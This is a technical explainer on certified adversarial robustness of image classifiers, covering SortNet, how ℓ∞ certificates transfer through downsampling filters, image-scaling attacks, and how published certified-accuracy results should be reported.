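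Distance neurons can pick out a maximum or a minimum, which makes the majority vote easy to compute. Take three inputs between 0 and 1 and the weights (2, 2, 1/2). The first two differences are 2 − x₁ and 2 − x₂, both at least 1, while the third is at most 1/2 and so never affects the maximum. With b = −2, the neuron returns −min(x₁, x₂). Two more neurons do the same for the other pairs. A neuron in the second layer, with all its weights equal to 2 and b = −2, then returns the largest of the three minima, which is the median. The certified radius is therefore the full 1/2 instead of 1/6.

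Zhang and colleagues proved that two layers are enough to represent every Boolean function and to compute the k-th largest input for any k. The number of neurons can be enormous, because this construction of the median needs one neuron for every possible majority of the inputs. A deeper network can compute the median with far fewer.

### Networks that sort

Sorting also avoids the limit. When the entries of a list change, sorting never increases the largest change, so a sorting layer keeps the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant at 1. An earlier design, GroupSort, sorts neurons in groups. Sorting large groups is slow, so researchers mostly used MaxMin, which sorts neurons in pairs.

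A MaxMin layer sorts its inputs in pairs and can at most double the total movement in the proof above, so the number of layers has to grow with the logarithm of d. Zhang and colleagues showed that a MaxMin network with at most 11 layers at 32×32, or 17 at 224×224, misses the median by at least 1/4 on some input. Each doubling of the image height adds two layers to the required depth. Representing every Boolean function requires a depth proportional to d. Earlier researchers had used at most four layers because deeper MaxMin networks are hard to train. On MNIST, a GroupSort network that sorts in pairs classified 97% of clean digits correctly but certified only 2% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

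Zhang and colleagues combined both ideas in SortNet. Each neuron adds its own constants to the inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum. In the practical version, the weights shrink by a fixed factor ρ from one rank to the next:

(1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ², …

With ρ = 0.3, the usual setting, the three largest values receive weights of 0.7, 0.21 and 0.063. Setting ρ to 0 leaves only the largest, which gives a distance neuron.

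### Training without sorting

SortNet avoids sorting during training by independently dropping each of a neuron's inputs with probability ρ and taking the maximum of the rest. The largest value is the maximum with probability 1 − ρ, the second largest with probability (1 − ρ)ρ, and so on, so the average result is exactly the weighted sum of the sorted values. At test time, the ten largest values are enough for numerical accuracy.

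Maxima are also hard to train, because only one input determines the output and each training step would adjust very few weights. Training therefore starts with a smooth substitute, the ℓp norm with p = 8, in which all inputs have some influence. p rises gradually to 1,000, and the last few passes through the data use the true maximum. The network can shift its neurons' outputs to an average of zero but can't rescale them, because that would change the Lipschitz constant.

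The training loss emphasizes correct classification at first and large margins later. Training requires no adversarial attacks and no interval bounds for the SortNet layers, so it is fast. On 64×64 ImageNet, one pass through the data took 12 minutes, compared with four and a half hours for CROWN-IBP.

### Certified accuracy at 32×32 and 64×64

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' best certified results on each dataset, in percent. Except at 8/255, the network ends in two ordinary layers, which they certified with IBP.

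| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | 2/255 | 67.7 | 57.8 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | 8/255 | 54.8 | 41.5 | 40.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 64×64 | 1/255 | 25.7 | 21.6 | 18.2 |
| ImageNet, 64×64 | 1/255 | 14.8 | 11.9 | 9.5 |

SortNet did best with large perturbation budgets and small images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its certified accuracy was more than five points above that of the strongest interval-based method in the paper's comparison, and 15 points above that of a converted smoothing certificate. Its 9.5% on 64×64 ImageNet was a record in 2022, but De Palma's 14.1% has since surpassed it.

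### Why accuracy stays low

The network misclassifies 85% of the ImageNet photographs even without an attack, and attacks reduce its accuracy to 11.9%, so loose certificates cannot explain the result. The weakness belongs to the term R* − R, which measures how much worse a trained classifier performs than the best possible one.

In principle, distance networks can fit their training data. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) proves that if differently labelled training images are at least 2r apart, a network with L layers can certify all of them at radius r. The construction stores the training images and finds the nearest one. For n images in K classes, it needs at most about

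n/(L − 1) + K + 2d

neurons per layer. For CIFAR-10 and six layers this comes to 16,000, roughly three times the width that Zhang and colleagues used. For 64×64 ImageNet and five layers it comes to 346,000, or 67 times their width, mostly because of the 1.28 million training images. The proof therefore says little about what a network of realistic size can learn from ImageNet. Nor does it promise anything about new photographs, whose nearest neighbour in the ℓ∞ norm may show something else entirely.

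More capacity has helped only a little so far. A version of SortNet with about four times the computation raised certified accuracy on 64×64 ImageNet from 9.0% to 9.5%. Training matters at least as much, but a method that works on one dataset may not work on another. The training strategy in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* raised the certified accuracy of distance networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 35.4% to 40.1%. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on Tiny-ImageNet, they got 11.0%, well below the original method's 16.3%. They suspect the number of classes is the cause.

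They also name the lack of a good convolutional design as an open problem. Most of their networks connect every neuron to the whole image, so the networks must learn to recognize an edge or a texture separately at each position. This handicap plausibly grows with resolution, though they did not test that.

The design of SortNet's neurons may be part of the problem. With ρ = 0.3, three inputs carry 97% of the weight in each neuron, whether it has 3,072 inputs or 12,288. Such a neuron can't easily average many pixels, which is how both smoothing and ℓ2 networks benefit from larger images. This would fit a CIFAR-10 experiment in which raising ρ from 0 to a moderate value, so that more than one input counts, often improved certified accuracy by more than five points. Nobody has yet trained these networks on the same photographs at several resolutions to test whether the problem grows with image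 size.

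## When a low-resolution certificate holds for the original image

The ℓ∞ certificates from interval bounds and SortNet cover images only up to 64×64 pixels, but a system can shrink a photograph to that size before classifying it. Block averaging already transferred ℓ2 radii from small images to large ones for smoothing and Lipschitz networks. It also works for ℓ∞ budgets and for every kind of certificate, provided the shrinking is treated as part of the classifier.

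### The transfer proof

Let D be the downsampler, the fixed operation that turns a large image into a small one, and let f be a classifier for small images. The whole pipeline gives a large image x the label f(D(x)), as if D were the network's first layer. The gain G is the largest factor by which D can enlarge a perturbation in the chosen norm. If f has a certificate at D(x) for all perturbations of size up to G·ε, then the pipeline has one at x for all perturbations of size up to ε:

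1. The attacker replaces x with x + δ, where δ has a size of at most ε.
2. By the definition of the gain, D(x + δ) differs from D(x) by at most G·ε.
3. The certificate for f covers every small image within that distance, so f gives D(x + δ) the same label as D(x).

The argument holds for any f and any certification method, although a smoothing certificate still has its small probability of failure. Therefore, even if the attacker knows both D and f, the pipeline's certified accuracy at ε on the large images is at least f's certified accuracy at G·ε on the shrunken ones.

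Averaging over non-overlapping blocks has an ℓ∞ gain of 1, and transferring the certificate to the original image loses almost nothing. To change one value of the small image by ε, an attacker can change every value in the corresponding block by ε. The pipeline is therefore exactly as robust as f, or possibly more robust where some values in a block are too close to 0 or 1 to change by ε. IBP also loses nothing if the averaging is its first layer.

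### Gains of common filters

The usual resizing methods compute each value of the small image as a weighted sum of values in the large one. As with a neuron's weighted sum, an ℓ∞ attacker can change it by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are w₁, w₂, …, then

G = the largest value of |w₁| + |w₂| + … for any value of the small image.

The weights add up to 1 because a uniformly grey image has to keep its shade. The gain is therefore 1 if no weight is negative, and above 1 otherwise.

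*On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) describes the standard resizing filters. The box filter averages pixels equally, and the bilinear filter gives pixels less weight the further they are from the centre. Both use only nonnegative weights. The bicubic and Lanczos filters also use some negative weights, which keeps edges crisper.

The code in Pillow's *Resample.c*, part of a widely used Python imaging library, shows how much this matters. When it halves an image with the bicubic filter, each output value depends on eight input values along each axis, with the weights

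−0.0117, −0.0352, 0.1133, 0.4336, 0.4336, 0.1133, −0.0352, −0.0117.

The absolute values of the one-dimensional weights add up to 1.1875. Each two-dimensional weight is the product of a horizontal and a vertical weight, so the absolute values of the two-dimensional weights add up to 1.1875², or about 1.41. The table gives the gains for halving the height and width, and the change in grey levels that f must withstand if the budget on the large image is 2/255.

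| Filter | Gain along one axis | Gain in two dimensions | Change f must withstand |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Copying every second pixel | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Box (block average) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bilinear | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bicubic | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2.8 |
| Lanczos | 1.40 | 1.97 | 3.9 |

Stronger reduction changes the bicubic filter's gain only slightly. As the reduction factor grows, the gain approaches 1.17 along one axis and 1.36 in two dimensions.

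The gain of 1.41 is the worst case for a single output value. Neighbouring outputs share inputs but weight them differently, so an attacker generally cannot push all of them that far at once. A verifier that treats the filter as a layer and tracks these dependencies could certify more than the gain alone allows. Block averaging and bilinear filters do not enlarge the perturbation, so they leave no loss for such a verifier to recover.

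Averaging shrinks perturbations in the ℓ2 norm. The mean of a k×k block changes by at most 1/k times the ℓ2 norm of the changes to its pixels, so the gain is 1/k. An ℓ2 radius of R on the small image therefore becomes kR on the large one, as in the theorem of Cohen and colleagues for smoothing. Copying one pixel from each block has an ℓ2 gain of 1, because the attacker can put the whole perturbation on the copied pixels.

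### More pixels cannot lower the best achievable robustness

The transfer proof implies that R*, the highest robust accuracy that any classifier could reach, cannot fall as resolution rises. This holds when the low-resolution images are made by shrinking the same labelled photographs with a downsampler whose ℓ∞ gain is 1. If f is the best possible classifier for the small versions at some ℓ∞ budget, then shrinking a large photograph and applying f is at least as robust at that budget as f is on the small version. The best classifier for the large photographs must therefore do at least as well. The same argument shows that the best achievable certified accuracy cannot fall either.

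Shafahi and colleagues showed this for digits enlarged by copying pixels, which adds no information. The argument here also covers real photographs, because the downsampler can discard detail. The bicubic filter gives a weaker result, that robustness at ε on the large images is at least as good as robustness at 1.41ε on the small ones.

If robust accuracy falls when someone moves a task to larger versions of the same photographs and keeps the same budget per value, the cause must be the classifier or its training. If only certified accuracy falls, the cause may also be the proof method. For example, in the vegetable-seed experiment of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, the typical change per value needed to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell as resolution rose. If the small images had come from averaging the large ones, the 64×64 network, placed behind the downsampler, would have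 kept its tolerance of about four grey levels on the 400×400 photographs.

The argument does not show that R* is high, and at 8/255 it might be low at every size. The argument also does not apply to a comparison between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because their images and labels differ. If a robust classifier exists for the small images, one exists for the large images too, but training on the large images may not find it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks came close with strong adversarial training, but those with little or none did not. The accuracy a classifier loses by discarding detail has to be measured separately.

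### What the deployed system has to do

The proof covers one particular downscaling function D, so the deployed system must apply that same D to every raw image. The perturbation budget must also limit changes to the raw image. Most systems already have a scaling step where D can go. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) points out that real images come in many sizes, so a practical system must scale them before the network.

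Using the same resizer can be difficult. Parmar and colleagues found that filters with the same name produce very different images in different libraries. Pillow widened its bilinear and bicubic filters in proportion to the reduction. OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch, with their default settings at the time, kept the width fixed and so skipped most of the pixels at large reductions. When Parmar and colleagues shrank face photographs from 1024×1024 to 299×299, the fixed-width filters made hair and glasses look noisier. The library's version can matter too, since Pillow's bilinear and bicubic filters read a fixed 2×2 or 4×4 pixels until version 2.7.0, according to its release notes.

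Both kinds of bilinear filter have an ℓ∞ gain of 1, so either can support a certificate. But a certificate computed with one does not carry over to a system that uses the other, because f then receives a different small image, which may lie outside the certified region.

D also includes any other preprocessing, and the gain of several steps in a row is at most the product of their gains. Cropping at a fixed position, such as the centre, has a gain of 1, since it discards some values and leaves the rest unchanged. If the system chooses the crop by detecting an object, a tiny perturbation could shift the crop and change nearly every value that f receives.

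Standardization has a much larger gain. For most networks, each colour channel must first have its mean subtracted and then be divided by its standard deviation, which is about 0.225 for ImageNet. Dividing by 0.225 multiplies every perturbation by 4.4, so a radius measured after standardization is 4.4 times as large but represents the same robustness. Cohen and colleagues therefore added their noise to the original pixel values and made standardization the first layer of the base classifier, so their radii refer to the original image.

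For a compressed file, the guarantee applies to the decoded pixels, so it covers any edit to the file that keeps those pixels within the budget. It may not cover a small change that an attacker makes before someone else saves the picture as a JPEG, because compression can enlarge the change considerably. JPEG rounds the strength of each wave pattern in an 8×8 block to one of a few levels, so a tiny change can tip a pattern to the next level and alter the whole block.

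### Rounding to whole grey levels

Averages of pixel values are usually fractions, and many image libraries round them to whole grey levels. Rounding can enlarge the difference between two values. For example, 100.49 and 100.51 become 100 and 101. If the ℓ∞ budget is a whole number of levels, n, and downsampling has a gain of 1 (it does not enlarge the largest pixel change), rounding does not push the change over the budget.

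To see why, suppose the perturbation raises a value of the small image from a to b. With a gain of 1, b is at most a + n. Because n is a whole number, a + n rounds to exactly n levels above the rounded a. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so b rounds to at most n levels above the rounded a. The same reasoning covers a decrease, and clipping to the range from 0 to 255 never enlarges a difference. Whole-level budgets are natural here because a raw image stored in whole levels cannot change by a fraction of a level.

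Negative weights increase the effect of rounding. With a budget of one level, bicubic halving can change a value by up to 1.41 levels, which may become 2 after rounding. Pillow resizes horizontally, rounds, resizes vertically and rounds again. The horizontal pass can turn one level into 1.19, which may round to 2, and the vertical pass can turn those 2 into 2.4, which may round to 3. To use the transfer proof with this code, f would need a certificate for three levels to cover a budget of one. Rounding has a smaller relative effect at a budget of eight levels, where f needs a certificate for 12 levels instead of 11.3.

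Pillow also stores its weights as multiples of 2⁻²² when it resizes these images, so their sum may differ from 1 by about a millionth. In rare cases this could change how a value rounds, so a fully rigorous certificate would have to use the stored weights.

Rounding is worse for ℓ2 certificates. Suppose the attacker changes a single value in each k×k block by one level. Each block average moves by only 1/k² of a level, but if the average was close to a rounding boundary, the rounded average moves by a full level. The perturbation then has the same ℓ2 norm in both images, so the gain is 1 instead of 1/k. A system that relies on the larger ℓ2 radius should pass the unrounded averages to the network.

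### What averaging removes and what it lets through

Block averaging keeps the average of a perturbation over each block and removes the deviations from that average. A checkerboard perturbation, which alternately raises and lowers neighbouring values by ε, disappears under 2×2 averaging. Random changes of +ε and −ε mostly cancel, and after 7×7 averaging their typical size is ε/7. A 7×7 block can change in 49 independent directions per colour channel, and averaging removes 48 of them.

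An ℓ∞ attacker only needs to change each block's average, which downsampling preserves. Brightening a whole block by ε raises its average by ε. Any pattern that is coarse compared with the blocks, such as a colour tint or a large dark patch, survives averaging at nearly full strength. After 7×7 averaging, the longest perturbation of a 224×224 image within an ℓ∞ budget is exactly as long as the longest one of a 32×32 image. The attacker therefore has as much power over f as if the image had been 32×32 from the start. Downsampling doesn't make f more robust to ℓ∞ attacks, but it keeps the extra pixels from making f less robust.

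Copying every second pixel can instead turn the checkerboard into a uniform change. If the attacker raised all the copied pixels, the whole small image becomes brighter by ε. This is aliasing, in which a fine pattern turns into a coarse one. Each value still changes by only ε, as a gain of 1 requires.

### Resizing defences without a proof

Resizing has a poor reputation as a defence. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) describes a defence by Xie and colleagues that places a random layer in front of the classifier to rescale each image to a random size and pad it with zeros. Guo and colleagues tried to remove perturbations by transforming the image, for example by cropping and rescaling it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) broke both defences, reducing accuracy on ImageNet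 to 0%. The attacks used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) against Xie and colleagues' defence and a root-mean-square change of 0.005 (1.3 grey levels) against Guo and colleagues'.

These defences had seemed strong because they made gradients hard to use. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, and a transformation can make it random or leave it undefined. Athalye and colleagues had an answer to each problem:

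- For a transformation without a useful gradient, they ran it normally but pretended, when computing the gradient, that it had left the image unchanged. This works because a cleaned image looks much like the original.
- For a random transformation, they averaged the gradient over many random draws and so found perturbations that work for most of them.

Seven of nine uncertified defences accepted at one conference in 2018 relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partially.

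These failures do not contradict the transfer proof. Xie and colleagues placed their layer in front of an ordinary network, and tiny perturbations can change such a network's predictions. Resizing with non-negative weights and padding with zeros have an ℓ∞ gain of 1, so an attacker can still pass such a perturbation through to the network. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes that a single deterministic transformation gives no protection against an attacker who knows it. In a certified pipeline, D is such a transformation, so all the protection comes from f.

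A preprocessor can contribute to robustness if the proof covers it, as it does for the denoisers used in randomized smoothing. Some early defences also tried to clean the input, but according to *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), stronger attacks soon broke them. A smoothing certificate holds regardless of the denoiser's gradients. Athalye and colleagues excluded defences with provable claims from their study.

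### Image-scaling attacks

Other attacks target the downsampler. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) created pictures whose content changes when a program shrinks them, so the classifier receives a picture of something different from what a person sees in the original. They fooled image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent without knowing which scaling method or image size the services used.

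In *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), Quiring, Klein and colleagues traced the weakness to filters that read only a few pixels. A filter that reads w×w pixels for each output value and shrinks the image by a factor of k in height and width uses at most (w/k)² of the pixels. When k is 7, copying the nearest pixel uses 2% of them, and a bilinear filter with a fixed width of 2 uses 8%. An attacker can embed the target image in those pixels and leave the rest unchanged.

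In tests on ImageNet photographs, Quiring and colleagues' attack images almost always produced the intended class after scaling, but the manipulation was harder to hide. The 36 participants missed it in most checks when the images were made for the fixed-width filters of OpenCV and TensorFlow and the reduction exceeded a factor of five, but they always saw the hidden picture in images made for Pillow's wider bilinear and bicubic filters.

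According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), image-scaling attacks would succeed even if neural networks were robust against adversarial examples. That is true, because a robust network that receives a clear picture of a dog should call it a dog. But it does not contradict the transfer proof, because the attacks far exceed the usual ℓ∞ budgets. Quiring and colleagues' attack minimizes the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation and limits individual values only to the valid range from 0 to 255. If the gain is 1, no value in the small image can change by more than the largest change in the large one. Darkening a pixel of the small image by 100 grey levels therefore requires changing at least one value of the large image by 100 levels or more, while a budget of 8/255 allows a change of only 8.

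A low-resolution ℓ∞ certificate holds for the original image even when the downscaling function D copies single pixels, the method most exposed to scaling attacks. These attacks change a few pixels by large amounts, which a small ℓ∞ budget rules out. A system certified for 8/255 may therefore still be vulnerable to a scaling attack, because the certificate doesn't cover changes that large.

Area averaging is the better choice if such attacks are a concern. If the image is shrunk by k×k averaging instead of by copying one pixel per block, an ℓ2 attacker needs a perturbation at least k times as large to produce the same change in the small picture. When Quiring and colleagues designed attacks specifically against averaging, the attacks always produced the intended class but largely overwrote the original picture. For one of the two attacks, the average similarity score was 8.6 decibels, which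 means a typical change of about 95 grey levels per pixel value.

Quiring and colleagues also offer a repair for systems that have to keep a vulnerable filter. Before scaling, the repair replaces each pixel that the filter will read with the median of the surrounding pixels that it will not read. If no input to a median changes by more than ε, the median changes by at most ε. The repair therefore has an ℓ∞ gain of 1, and the transfer proof covers it even though a median is not a weighted sum with fixed weights.

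## What is lost at low resolution, and what published results show

Averaging a photograph down to 64×64 preserves an ℓ∞ certificate but discards detail that a classifier might need to distinguish classes. For everyday photographs, this reduces accuracy much less than certified training itself does, but for some other tasks the loss of detail can make the certificate nearly worthless.

### Accuracy from 16 to 224 pixels

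Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*, shrank every ImageNet photograph to 64×64, 32×32 and 16×16 pixels and kept all 1,000 classes. Their best networks classified 67.7% of the test images correctly at 64×64, 59.0% at 32×32 and 40.1% at 16×16. At 32×32, they matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network that used about 50 times as many pixels per image.

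Larger networks benefited more from the extra detail. Increasing the resolution from 32×32 to 64×64 raised accuracy by 5.6 points for networks with 0.44 million parameters, 7.1 points at 1.6 million and 8.6 points at about 37 million.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared six downsampling filters from the Pillow library. Five gave very similar accuracy, and the sixth, which copies the nearest pixel, was always worst. They used the box filter for their other experiments, so the downsampler has an ℓ∞ gain of 1. The downsampler also squeezes every photograph into a square. This does not affect the gain, but a deployed system would have to distort its images in the same way.

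Newer networks lose much less accuracy at 64×64. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, studied networks that cut an image into square patches and process each patch as one unit. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy, in percent, of one such network with about 100 million parameters.

| Image size | 16×16 patches | 4×4 patches | Single pixels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 64×64 | 69.2 | 80.0 | 80.9 |
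| 128×128 | 79.0 | 81.8 | 82.4 |
| 224×224 | 82.6 | 84.3 | 84.6 |

Shrinking the images from 224×224 to 64×64 lowers accuracy by 13.4 points with 16×16 patches, but by only 3.7 points with single-pixel patches. A 64×64 image contains only 16 of the large patches, so most of the apparent loss comes from processing the small image too coarsely. A second network reached 81.3% at 64×64, the best result Wang and colleagues report at that size. Much larger networks with more training data do better at full size, so 3.7 points may underestimate the loss.

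A network that never trained on small images loses about as much accuracy at 64×64. In *LR0.FM*, Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) tested networks that classify a picture by comparing it with the written names of the classes. They shrank the pictures with a bicubic filter, then enlarged them to the network's input size. Averaged over 15 datasets, one network's accuracy was 69.6% at 224×224, 68.8% at 128×128 and 65.2% at 64×64, but only 53.5% at 32×32 and 28.1% at 16×16. Many of the mistakes were near misses, such as confusing a vulture with a bald eagle.

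Adding a super-resolution network before the classifier to try to restore fine detail did not help. In a separate comparison at 16×16, the best of five such networks lowered average accuracy from 25.0% to 20.9%. A restored image can contain plausible detail, but it has no more information about the original than the small image had.

### Certified accuracy on 64×64 ImageNet

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues trained the first certified network for 64×64 ImageNet, a wide residual network with ten layers and about 8 million parameters that covered all 1,000 classes. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, its certified accuracy on 10,000 validation images was 6.13% (a verified error of 93.87%). A classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust and has a certified accuracy of 0.1%.

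The best current result, from De Palma in February 2026, certifies 14.12% of the images at the same budget, with a clean accuracy of 28.62%. Both figures are averages over six training runs.

The table divides the gap between ordinary accuracy at full size and certified accuracy at 64×64 into steps. The first row comes from Wang and colleagues' single-pixel network, and the later results come from De Palma's first run.

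| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shrink the images from 224×224 to 64×64 | 84.6 | 80.9 | 3.7 |
| Use an adversarially trained CNN-7 instead | 80.9 | 40.3 | 40.6 |
| Use certified training instead of adversarial training | 40.3 | 28.2 | 12.1 |
| Count only images that survive AutoAttack at 1/255 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 10.3 |
| Count only images that the verifier certifies | 17.9 | 14.0 | 3.9 |

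The difference in the second row has several causes, since the CNN-7 has a much simpler design as well as a different training method. But shrinking the photographs lowers an ordinary network's accuracy by only about four points, while the best ordinary and best certified accuracies at 64×64 are 67 points apart. Certified training therefore limits accuracy more than low resolution does now. Even the 16×16 network from 2017 classified more clean images correctly (40.1%) than the certified network does at 64×64.

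A robust classifier might depend on fine detail more than an ordinary one does. Under attack, Singh and colleagues' largest convolutional network at 224×224 was more than twice as accurate as De Palma's adversarially trained CNN-7 at 64×64, even though Singh's network faced a larger perturbation budget. But the networks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show how much resolution contributed. Training the same robust network at both sizes would show its effect.

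Full-size photographs can also be given stronger certificates than those obtained through a 64×64 image. At 1/255, Salman and colleagues' 2019 smoothed classifiers certified about twice De Palma's share of images at 224×224, although their guarantees are only probabilistic.

### What the 64×64 result covers

De Palma's certificates cover the 64×64 test images. They extend to the original photographs only if the deployed system downsamples the photographs itself and the certificate accounts for the downsampling filter's gain.

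The full budget of one grey level carries over with the box filter, but only about 0.7 of a level does with a bicubic filter. Because photographs are stored in whole levels, a budget of 0.7 is too small to cover any change to one.

The 14.1% also describes a test set. To certify a user's new photograph, someone would have to run the verifier on it, and De Palma acknowledges that this takes too long for real-time use.

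The result also does not show what certified training would achieve at 1/255 on 224×224 images. The same per-pixel budget allows perturbations with a larger ℓ2 norm at that size, which may do more damage, but the larger images may also contain additional cues.

Such a cue helps only if its contrast is high enough. An attacker with a budget of one grey level can erase any pattern that differs from its background by one level or less, however many pixels it covers. The contrast between classes can matter far more than the budget. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports certified accuracy of 94.0% on MNIST digits against changes of up to 76 grey levels, and 28.2% on Tiny-ImageNet against changes of up to one level.

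### How much a small difference means

Some differences between published scores are due to chance. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten copies of a small network on MNIST with different random seeds, which determine the random choices made during training. All ten reached about 99.4% accuracy. At a budget of 0.007, a verifier certified an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between copies.

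Repeating the experiment with photographs of Mars, in which the network has to detect frost, gave standard deviations of up to 11.8 points. The same study also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness. None gave confidence intervals, and the largest improvement in any of them was 9.85 points.

The extreme figures probably do not apply to certified training. Le and Cao used ordinary training, which does nothing to make a network easy to verify, so small differences in the weights can determine whether a proof succeeds. De Palma's six certified training runs on 64×64 ImageNet were much more consistent. The 95% confidence interval for their average is ±0.19 points, which implies a standard deviation between runs of about 0.2 points.

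A different experimental setup can change certified accuracy much more than a different seed. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* repeated De Palma's method on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with different code and a different teacher, the adversarially trained network that the certified network learns to imitate. The method certified 59.8% of the images, compared with 64.6% in De Palma's own first run. This 4.8-point difference is 20 times the ±0.24-point margin that De Palma gives for this benchmark.

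A half-point improvement can be real within one study, but the same difference can be weak evidence when the results come from different studies. On 64×64 ImageNet, De Palma's method scores 14.12%, compared with 13.56% for the same training without a teacher, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. If the two figures came from different groups, a difference in code or tuning could easily explain the gap.

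The choice of test images is another source of error. The standard error of a 14% score is about 0.16 percentage points with 50,000 images and about 1.6 with 500. De Palma's 5.6% on the first 500 images is more than five standard errors below the 14.0% for the full validation set, so those 500 images are not like a random sample.

Tuning can also make published results misleading. De Palma chose settings using the evaluation images, as earlier researchers had, so the scores are comparable with theirs but probably slightly too high. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out that every method has settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy. They object that most papers publish only one combination, and many do not explain the choice.

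Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically for each method's Pareto front, the set of results where neither clean nor certified accuracy can rise without lowering the other. For most methods, they found settings that beat the published ones on both measures. With these settings, recent progress looked much smaller, especially at larger budgets. No method was best throughout. SABR generally led where clean accuracy was high, while MTL-IBP, which adds an interval loss to an adversarial one, gave stronger certified results.

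### Tasks where detail decides the label

ImageNet photographs usually show a large object near the middle, which suits low resolution. In a medical scan or a page of text, the label may depend on a few pixels.

*CHAMMI-75* (2025) measures how lower resolution affects the task of recognizing which parts of a cell contain a particular protein, using microscope images of single cells. Shrinking the images from 1024×1024 to 256×256 lowered scores by less than one point on one set of categories and about three on another. The largest drop was in a score that gives every category equal weight, because the network missed some of the rare categories at low resolution. A small average loss can therefore occur alongside a serious loss on rare categories. The 256×256 images still had 16 times as many pixels as a 64×64 image.

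Shrinking an image by averaging reduces the contrast of small features as well as their size. For example, a 1024×1024 scan might contain a 4×4-pixel spot that is 40 grey levels brighter than its surroundings. Shrinking the scan to 64×64 replaces each block of 16×16 pixels with its average. If the spot lies within one block, it covers a sixteenth of the block's area and raises the average by only 2.5 levels.

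A second scan is identical to this one except that the spot is missing. The small versions of the two scans differ by 2.5 levels in a single pixel, and an image halfway between them is 1.25 levels from each. If the spot decides the diagnosis, no classifier of the small images can be both correct and certified on the two scans at a budget of 1.25 levels or more. At full size the scans are 40 levels apart, so in principle a classifier could withstand changes of almost 20 levels.

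Shrinking has therefore lowered R*, the best achievable robust accuracy. A classifier may still have a valid certificate for the answer "healthy" on the shrunken version of the scan that had the spot. The certificate proves that small changes to the shrunken scan will not alter the answer, but the answer is wrong. Certified accuracy counts this as a failure only if the test labels come from experts who saw the full-size scan.

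Letters 10 pixels high in a 224×224 image also shrink to less than 3 pixels high at 64×64, which is too small to tell many of them apart. In segmentation, where the network labels every pixel, each pixel of the small image covers a block 3.5 pixels wide in the original. If a boundary between two classes runs through that block, the pixel's label will be wrong for at least one side, even if the label is certified.

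The Mars experiment shows that a low-resolution certificate can mean little in practice. Le and Cao chose frost detection as a safety-critical task, but converted the photographs to 28×28 grey images before verifying the networks. The largest budget they list for this task is 0.0009, or about a quarter of a grey level. Even with a downsampler whose gain is 1, a certificate for that budget would cover no change to a photograph stored in whole grey levels.

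### What a paper should report

A paper with certificates for small images should include:

- **The budget:** its size in grey levels before standardization, and the image size at which it applies.
- **The downsampler:** the library, version, filter and rounding, its gain in the relevant norm, and whether the certified pipeline includes it.
- **The cost of shrinking:** the accuracy of the same ordinary network on the small and the full-size images, for each class if rare classes or small features matter.
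- **The test:** clean, attacked and certified accuracy on the same images, how many there were, how the researchers chose them, and the verifier's time limit.
- **The variation:** results from several seeds with confidence intervals, using settings chosen on images outside the test set.
- **The trade-off:** certified accuracy at several levels of clean accuracy, as Kaulen and colleagues recommend.
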